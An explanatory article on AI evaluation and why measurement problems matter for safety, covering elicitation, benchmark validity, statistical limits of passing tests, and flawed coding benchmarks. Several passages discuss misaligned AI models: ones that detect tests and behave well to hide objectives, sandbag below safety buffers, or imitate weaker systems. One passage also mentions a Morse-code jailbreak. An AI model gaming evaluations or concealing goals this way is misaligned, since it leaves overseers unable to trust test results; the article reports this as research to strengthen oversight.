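# Why AI measurement problems matter for safety: undetected harms, the pace of progress and decisions made without clear evidence

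## What is measured when an AI system is tested, and why does safety depend on it?

AI evaluation means testing what an artificial intelligence system can do and how it tends to behave. The companies that build the most capable systems run these tests before releasing a new one, and outside organisations and government institutes run some too. The results inform decisions about whether to release a system, to whom, and with which protections, so the quality of the tests affects safety. If a test misses a dangerous ability, or leaves people unsure how quickly abilities are growing, even well-meaning people can make the wrong decisions.

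### Why developers have to test at all

An engineer can find out whether a payroll program can handle a new tax by reading its code. This does not work for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes how these models are made. Developers set up a network of simple connected units, and a training process adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") over huge quantities of text and other data until the outputs improve. Nobody writes in the ability to find a software bug or explain a laboratory protocol. The model acquires these abilities during training, though the training objective may be as simple as predicting the next word.

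A finished model holds billions or trillions of these adjustable numbers, and what it has learned is spread across many of them. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. They also cannot give a quantified assurance that a particular failure will stay below a particular rate, as mature safety-critical industries often have to. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Declare and Justify* that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes not even after testing. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2023 called predicting the abilities of an untrained model "a fun guessing game".

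### The basic terms

An evaluation is any procedure for finding out what an AI system can do or tends to do, from a question set to a trial with human participants. A benchmark is an evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to compare systems. GPQA, for example, consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and developers report scores on it when they release new models.

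Capability means what a system can do when given good prompts, tools and resources. Propensity means what it tends to do in ordinary use. A model may know how to answer a hazardous question but decline to, and how often it declines can change even if its knowledge doesn't. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI systems for biological risks, tracks such changes with 542 prompts that range from harmless biology to topics it thinks developers should restrict. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' results stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%, a change that a single test on launch day would have missed.

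Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a system's full capability through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training, and it can change the system's score. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered the published score of its main model, GPT-6 Astra, on a biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model, unlike those it was compared with, had been allowed to search the web during the test. The difference was small, but it came from the test conditions alone.

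A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or show the limits of their ability. Some biology tests have been approaching saturation for a while. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Once a system beats nearly all the experts, a higher score on the same questions is little evidence of whether it could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

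### From a feared danger to a decision

For example, people fear that someone without training could use an AI system to make a pathogen or toxin they could not otherwise have made. OpenAI's *chatgpt agent*, the safety document for an assistant the company released in 2025, expresses this fear as a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its "High" level at the point where a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

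The danger lies mostly in the future. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent (a system that acts with little supervision) has ever started a weapons project, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen on its own. Some experts also argue that the remaining obstacles, such as getting equipment and regulated materials and carrying out difficult procedures, would still stop most novices, even with an AI system's help.

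Testers cannot directly measure whether an AI system would help people build a biological weapon. Asking volunteers to build one would be unethical, and even a study that stops well short of that can raise problems under national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, or produce findings that are dangerous to publish. Testers therefore use stand-ins, such as written questions or harmless procedures that require similar skills, like culturing low-risk bacteria. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a recent, more elaborate stand-in, in which the research firm Sequitur asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and then design checks on its own results. The most direct stand-in is an uplift study, which compares people who have an AI system with people who don't on a harmless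 version of the work. Uplift is how much better people perform with the system than without it.

Someone then has to draw a conclusion from the score. GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI released on 30 October 2026, shows unusually clearly why this is difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological tests, including protocol troubleshooting, virology and a screen for whether coronaviruses can enter cells. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model runs on the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no added training. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On a set of questions about biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%.

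GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 have identical weights but score 15 points apart on a test of knowledge, at 63.3% and 78.3%. GPT-6 Astra's score reflects its refusals as well as what it knows. OpenAI tries to correct for this with another score that counts every refusal as a right answer, because safety training may be hiding the ability. OpenAI treats 80% as indicative of High capability, and GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85.0% with the adjustment and 78.3% without it, so whether it passes that threshold on this test depends on how refusals are scored.

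Even the right score does not show by itself how dangerous a system is. According to Barnett and Thiergart, a low score is reassuring only if the testers have thought of every relevant route to harm, no system could do the dangerous task while failing the test that stands in for it, and the elicitation was good enough. An alarming score indicates real danger only if a system that answers the questions could also help a novice complete the real work, which a written test cannot establish. OpenAI acknowledges in its document that its tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity for biological harm.

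The same leap occurs with harmless abilities. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, objects to developers who present a GPQA score as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning". She argues that multiple-choice questions in three sciences do not necessarily test reasoning, and that one user may take the score to mean the model can write a research paper while another takes it to mean the model can help with homework. Her objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

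The last step is the decision. OpenAI kept GPT-Rosalind-6 in the High category after it crossed the High threshold on three of four evaluations. OpenAI offers the model only to organisations it has approved, and requires them to have a qualified person review the outputs before they inform experiments. The one evaluation below the threshold did not change the outcome, so OpenAI evidently treats the thresholds as evidence for a judgement rather than as a mechanical rule. Companies also act on weaker evidence. OpenAI put its 2025 assistant in the same category while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the assistant had reached the threshold.

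### Two different gaps

Apollo Research, an organisation that builds and runs safety tests for advanced AI models, uses the term "evals gap" for a shortage of adequate tests. Company policies and laws rely on tests that either do not exist yet or cover only a few of the ways a given harm could occur. A single good set of tests can take a small research team months, and more capable systems need more tests and harder ones. Apollo thinks that money, people and time could close this gap.

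Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that test results from before a system's release do not reliably predict how useful or harmful it will be in real use. One of their examples is a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. Better funding for tests would not necessarily close the gap, because even a hundred carefully made tests can share the weakness that they were all run before the public used the system.

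*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that uncertainty about a system's behaviour can weaken human control even when the system's abilities haven't changed. This can happen, for instance, when nobody has tested a safeguard with the permissions and software components that the deployed system has.

### The argument and its conditions

The case for treating measurement as safety work is older than most of these tests. Earlier in the decade, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who had written a call for grant proposals on the subject for the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that few people want to build harmful AI and that the problem is not knowing how large the risks are or what form they will take. He did not think measuring the risks would solve everything, but he argued that it would make it easier to raise resources against them and would put political pressure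 on anyone indifferent to the harm. He expected the objection that the worst risks cannot be measured until they happen, and answered that researchers can study smaller versions early. For example, they can test whether a system learns to exploit the mistakes of hurried human graders well before any system could fool careful ones.

The argument consists of three claims: weak tests miss dangers, they make the pace of progress hard to judge, and both problems lead to worse decisions. Each claim could be true even if the others were false.

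Weak tests hide a danger only when a system has a harmful ability or tendency, the tests miss it, and later safeguards, such as filters and monitoring after release, also fail to catch it. Weak tests can also err in the other direction and indicate a danger that isn't there, so anyone who says that they hide dangers has to show that they tend to miss them. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) collects 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and reports that systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be reliably useful. These cases cannot show how common the pattern is, but they do show that a score can overstate what a system can do. In a test of dangerous knowledge, that error produces a false alarm.

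The claim about the pace of progress concerns comparisons over time. For it to hold, tests must become less reliable for comparing systems as those systems improve, either because scores approach the maximum or because test makers replace an old test with one on a different scale. The resulting uncertainty about timing must also be large compared with the time needed to prepare precautions. Misdating an ability by two months hardly matters if the safeguards are ready a year ahead.

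Developers plan to test future models for precursors, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and, if they find any, to halt until sufficient precautions are in place. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this works only if the precursors come first, if a wide enough gap in training compute separates them from the dangerous abilities, and if the tests are frequent enough to fall inside that gap. Writing in 2024, they knew of no method for predicting how large the gap would be, or whether there would be one.

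The claim about decisions asks for the most. Companies and governments must actually rely on the tests, they must be willing to act differently on better ones, and they must not already be making up for weak tests with extra caution. Some evidence supports the first two conditions. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers describe an early version of the model that, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. They reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request, and the public release followed on 17 November. (The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection.)

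Competition can make safety depend less on good tests. A firm that fears losing customers to a less cautious rival may release its model on much the same terms whatever the tests show, in which case better tests would change little. Caution can also reduce this dependence. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger is partly protected from the effects of its own poor tests, though its model may then refuse some questions from legitimate biologists.

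Governments face the same uncertainty with less information, since developers keep much of what they know about their systems private. They must choose between acting before evidence of a risk is firm and waiting while people may be exposed to it, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Early action can entrench rules that do nothing or do harm, while waiting can leave society unprotected. Better tests would ease the dilemma by providing some of the evidence sooner, but some of it, such as how millions of people end up using a system, comes only after release. Tests also can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Developers currently decide this themselves, and no established mechanism exists for checking their decision before a model is released.

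## What does it show when a system passes a test for danger?

A system passes a test for danger when the testers cannot get it to do the dangerous thing. Developers would like to conclude from a pass that the system lacks the ability. How strongly a pass supports that conclusion depends mainly on the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a dangerous ability when the system has one.

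### Why successes and failures count differently

If an AI system breaks into a computer during a test, it can break into that kind of computer. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such successes as a lower bound on what the system can do. A failure does not set an upper bound, because the system might have succeeded with better elicitation.

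One example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker overwrite parts of a program's memory. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The original 5% was correct as a lower bound, but anyone who took it as the model's limit would have badly underestimated the model.

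People who build AI systems accept much of this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international scientific meeting, mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some from leading AI developers, revised the agenda in 2026. They concluded that the worst behaviour found in an assessment typically sets only a lower bound on the worst harm a system could do, so most assessments tend to underestimate that harm. They also judged that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

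### How much a pass should change the estimate

A pass can still be good evidence without being proof. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a pass should change our estimate of the danger. In an invented example, suppose experts see a 20% chance before testing that a new system has a dangerous ability, and the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless systems. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless.

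| Invented example: 1,000 systems | Test with 60% sensitivity | Test with 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that pass | 80 | 10 |
| Harmless systems that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Chance that a system that passed is dangerous | 80 in 840, about 9.5% | 10 in 770, about 1.3% |

For the weaker test, the formula is (0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.95). Both tests would produce the same sentence in a safety document, that the testers found no dangerous ability, but the remaining danger is about seven times as likely after one as after the other. (Whether a company should release a system on a remaining chance of 1.3% is a separate question, which depends on the harm at stake.)

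The starting estimate matters too. If the experts had started with a 50% chance of danger, the chance after a pass would be about 30% with the weaker test and 5% with the stronger one. People who disagree about how dangerous AI systems are likely to be can therefore reasonably still disagree after seeing the same pass.

The example also shows that one success does not always prove a system is dangerous. The weaker test would flag 160 systems, and 40 of them would be harmless. A success proves that the system can do the test task, which is usually only a stand-in for the dangerous one.

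Testers usually don't report a test's sensitivity. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends measuring it with a positive control, in which testers run the test on a model they know has the ability and count how often they detect it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate, and argues that without this rate nobody can judge how much evidence a pass provides.

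A high false alarm rate also makes a pass less informative, even when the test catches most dangerous models. Kaur compares two attack campaigns that each succeed against 90% of dangerous models. If the first succeeds against only 10% of acceptable models, its failure to break a new model cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the second succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

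### What a clean record over many attempts rules out

Suppose testers try 100 times to get a system to do something dangerous and it never does. If its true success rate were 3%, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after no successes in *n* independent trials, the rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. At a 3% rate, the system would succeed around 30 times in 1,000 attempts.

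Drug-safety specialists use the rule of three, as regulators require, to put an upper limit on the possible rate of a side effect that no patient had during a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Guidance for medical reviewers in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a report of zero events also raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The rule assumes that testers would recognise every success.

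Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI safety benchmarks. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so a clean result still allows a harm rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. How useful that is depends on how common the harm would be in an unsafe model:

- If the model produced harmful output once in 100 prompts, it would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without doing so.
- If it did so once in 1,000 prompts, the chance of a clean result would be 59.4%, and testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring it below 5%.
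- At once in 100,000 prompts, they would need about 300,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100.

Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measuring them. The calculation is still a reason not to dismiss all safety benchmarks, because those of ordinary size can give good evidence about common failures. They give weak evidence about rare failures, which matter most when a single failure could be catastrophic.

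Rare failures also have far more chances to occur after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimated the probability that each prompt would produce harmful output, which is informative even when no harmful output appears, then extrapolated how the highest probabilities would grow as the number of prompts rose. Using 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts. This method improves on simply counting harmful outputs when a test produces none, but it assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt.

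### Why 100 attempts are rarely 100 independent trials

Trials are independent when knowing the outcome of one doesn't help you predict the outcome of another. AI tests often break this condition because many of their prompts come from a few templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse a slightly reworded version too, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

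Kaur gives a standard correction for prompts that share a template. If 100 prompts are split evenly among four templates, and results within each template have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 prompts carry about as much information as 29 independent ones. Putting 29 instead of 100 into the rule of three, which is only a rough guide here, raises the upper limit on the success rate from 3% to about 10%. The correction is larger when an expert sends 100 messages, each building on the last reply, because Kaur counts the whole effort as one trial. A second trial would require someone to start again.

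Readers cannot always make the correction from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results in developers' documents and finds that they were counted in different ways. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini models allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. The formula cannot be used on a "0%" reported without the number of trials. The paper covers only selected claims, so it does not establish how common these practices are.

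Even with perfect independence, the rule applies only to tasks like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 requests from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' requests. Those requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble what attackers would send.

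### The assumptions behind "it can't do this"

Barnett and Thiergart think the three assumptions they identify in *Declare and Justify*, about routes to harm, stand-ins and elicitation, may all be defensible when the danger is a person misusing the system. They think the assumptions are much harder to defend when the danger is the system acting on its own.

The Morse code case shows that testers can overlook a route to harm that sounds odd to them but still works. When testing for misuse, they only need to anticipate the routes an attacker could find. They may be able to do this for amateurs, but a government with specialist staff and secret knowledge is much harder to anticipate. A system acting on its own might also find routes that no human would think of.

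A stand-in task is valid if any system that could do the dangerous task could also do the stand-in. A system passes the test by failing the stand-in, so a pass is more convincing when the stand-in is easy. If a system cannot answer basic questions about a laboratory procedure, it seems unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through it. This reasoning fails if the system could help in another way. For instance, it might do badly on a written exam but still be good at working out from a photograph why an experiment went wrong.

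The third assumption, about elicitation, is that the system performs the test to the best of its abilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes explicit that this assumption underlies what safety researchers call inability arguments, which claim that a system is safe because it is not capable of the harm. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, against misuse, testers need only be better than attackers at getting results from the model. A developer can arrange this by giving testers a version without safety training, and the means to train it further, while giving the public only monitored access. Testers lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. For a system acting on its own, testers would have to get close to its true limit, and they have no established method for checking whether they have done so.

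Any doubt about these assumptions lowers the test's sensitivity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each assumption independently has a 90% chance of holding, and that the test misses the danger if any of them fails. Its sensitivity would then be at most about 73%. In the earlier example, the chance of danger after a pass would be at least 6.7%, down from 20% before the test. Such a pass is still evidence against danger, though Barnett and Thiergart are right that it falls well short of an upper bound on ability.

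Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about using one system's pass to clear the next, more capable one. Developers would also have to track everything that raises ability, including data, algorithms and computing power, which the two think may be feasible if developers report honestly. Accurate forecasts are harder, because nobody has a track record of making them from these tests, and there may be few generations of models left in which to build one. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justification is inadequate.

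### Can a test show that a system has no hidden objective?

Some safety claims are about how a system tends to behave. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) presents a simple argument for trusting a system that has passed many tests. The argument starts with even odds that the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. It assumes that a misaligned system would misbehave in 1% of tests, independently each time. After roughly 1,000 tests without misbehaviour, the odds that the system is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000.

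The argument depends on the 1% staying fixed. If a misaligned system can tell when it is being tested and behaves well during tests, it will pass all 1,000, just as a harmless system would. The odds then stay where they started, no matter how many tests it passes.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments increasingly want evidence that AI systems have no hidden objectives, but the usual tests examine only what systems do. A model that conceals an objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model that never had it, so better tests of behaviour would not distinguish the two.

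Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical version of this asymmetry. A fluent French speaker can pretend to be a beginner, but a beginner cannot pretend to be fluent to someone who speaks the language well. Similarly, Mahran proves that a system able to draw finer distinctions than its evaluator can present itself as the evaluator's equal, whereas enough testing will expose a system that draws coarser ones. No test of behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker system, but a sharper evaluator can help detect an imperfect one.

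The proof concerns what is possible in principle. It assumes that the system knows how its evaluator perceives things, and it does not show that any current system could imitate perfectly. However, Mahran cites work in which researchers trained models to approximate a weaker model's scores, so imperfect imitation is already feasible.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for properties that testers can break down into specific checks and whose failure would have moderate consequences. Their examples include demographic bias, robustness to specified problems and narrow limits on capability. They also accept that a test can show that a capability is present. They object to using such tests to claim that something is absent when a mistake could be catastrophic.

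Some people reply that aviation and medicine also rely on testing and probabilities rather than certainty. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than anyone understands how advanced AI systems fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what those products can do. They would supplement tests with evidence from inside the model, such as measurements of activity that help distinguish honest from deceptive answers, but concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to settle the matter. Mahran's theory also suggests caution, because a measurement that cannot distinguish two internal states cannot prove that one of them is absent.

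This argument is strongest for hidden objectives, because a system that has one may also have a reason to conceal it. The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities. A system with no tendency to conceal anything can still fail to show a capability because of poor elicitation, but testers can reduce that problem with more effort and use a positive control to measure how often they succeed.

### When the system is far below the danger level

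A pass is more convincing when the system did not come close to failing. Developers can therefore set the pass mark well below the level they fear. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this gap as a safety buffer, measured in months or in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The paper also favours tests that capture gradual progress over a plain pass or fail, because a system that completes one of ten steps is more reassuring than one that completes nine.

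Suppose a test score of 80% would indicate danger and a system scores 10%. If the best known prompts and tools would add at most 20 points, testers who missed all of that improvement would still be right that the system is below the danger level. Tests can therefore sometimes support confidence about what a system can't do, even when testers haven't found its exact limit.

However, the margin has to be larger than any plausible error, and GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% shows how large an error can be. That gap may be unusual, because Barnett and Thiergart think, with little certainty, that future systems may depend less on special software, which would make their abilities easier to bring out. They mainly criticize buffers meant to cover the next system, because warning signs and the dangerous ability could appear together. A wide margin also does not protect against a system that deliberately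 does badly, since it could choose how badly to do.

For the most capable systems, the margin has already shrunk in some areas. The 2026 Singapore revision noted that several developers' tests no longer ruled out a high risk of biological misuse. In that field, the argument that a system is safe because its margin is wide now applies mainly to weaker models.

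## Why do tests misjudge what a system can do?

A test score depends on the system's ability and on the test itself, including the software that runs it, the quality of its tasks and the range of skills it covers. Flaws in the test can make a system look weaker or stronger than it is.

### Weak elicitation

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with human testers.

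ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees and remembers. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories into summaries, as OpenAI designed it to do. The better score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. The two scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but that doesn't explain the gap, because Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none".

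OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to figure out the game again each turn. It also could no longer see its oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both issues, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with this finding.

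Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to test models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, so 62.7% is the right score for comparing Astra with other models. The 99.9% score is the better guide to what Astra can do for someone using OpenAI's own tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

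Testers also limit how much computing a model may use on each task. They often count this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A limit keeps tests affordable and their results comparable, but a model that fails may simply have run out of tokens.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to measure how much ability token limits hide. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so many attackers could afford to use abilities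 that a test with a stricter limit would have missed. Testing costs more because it requires several attempts at each of many tasks. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 for a single model.

Low token limits distort results most for long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit on its shorter cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the task length that the best models can handle rose from about 2 hours to 14.

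Extra computing raises scores on some benchmarks but barely changes them on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with large computing budgets. Scores were on average about 12 percentage points higher than with typical budgets on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. These averages are rough, because the gains varied a lot between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, the gain was about 0.3 points.

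One reason for SWE-Bench Pro's small gain is that testers already allow up to about 16 million tokens on it. HealthBench's usual token limit is small, but its scores still levelled off within that limit. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running a program, and helps little where the model gets weak feedback or none.

Testers can track how a model's score changes as they allow it more computing. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the model could probably do better with more. If it has levelled off, more computing is unlikely to help in that setup, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that different tools or a different way of using the computing might.

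Tests can also give a model too much help. McFadyen and colleagues let each model submit up to 999 answers to a task and counted its best one. In half of the attempts, they also told the model how well each answer had scored. In the attempts without this feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted. Counting the best answer makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked and try again, but it makes less sense for medical advice, because a patient usually can't tell which of several answers is best. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

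Most elicitation errors make systems look weaker than they are. This underestimate can grow if testers keep the same budget while newer models get better at using a larger one.

### Poor construct validity

A test can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Reuel objected to calling GPQA a test of "graduate-level reasoning", and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how common such problems are in other benchmarks.

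The Oxford-led team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model then screened out clearly unsuitable papers. The 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its makers claimed about the results.

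Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined the quality they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Only 16% used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. This matters because scores vary by chance, which is as likely to raise them as to lower them. If a model would answer 70% of all possible questions of some kind correctly, it could easily score anywhere from 61% to 79% on a random 100 of them. A six-point lead over another model on a test of that size may be due to chance alone.

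Other validity problems bias scores upward or downward. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the numbers in the problems are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that good results on these problems would not predict results with larger numbers, where language models struggle. These scores therefore overstate the models' ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format loses points, so its score understates its ability.

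Sometimes a test is sound but people claim too much from the result. Bean and colleagues consider the GSM8K benchmark a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they object when people treat a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general. ARC Prize avoids this mistake with its own benchmark. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

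The review counted good and bad practices but did not measure how wrong the resulting scores were, so it doesn't show that most benchmarks give badly misleading results. Some of the reviewers' judgements were also difficult. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review covered papers from academic conferences and may have missed tests that AI companies published on their own, which include many of those they use to look for dangerous abilities.

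### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

A benchmark can also contain questions with wrong answers, vague instructions or unfair marking. Several of the best-known benchmarks had many such questions even after experts had checked them.

SWE-bench Verified measures how well a system can fix real problems in public software projects. For each task, the system receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and an automatic test checks its solution. OpenAI had three experts review each candidate task before publishing the 500-task benchmark in 2024, and it became a standard way to report progress.

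OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. OpenAI took 138 tasks that one of its older models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each of them. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the automatic test required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the test checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the test also checked whether two others had been fixed.

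OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those tasks without inside information, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and this limit may partly explain why progress seemed to slow.

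The same benchmark also had a flaw that made models look stronger. Its tasks and solutions are public, and AI developers train models on large amounts of public text and code, so a model may have seen the answers before the test. Researchers call this contamination. When OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. On one, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes that was necessary to pass the hidden test. OpenAI showed that contamination occurs but did not estimate how many points it added to each model's score.

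OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents reviewed them, a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

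Most of the flaws, such as overly strict tests and misleading instructions, cause good solutions to fail. Others let incomplete solutions pass because the automatic test checks too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

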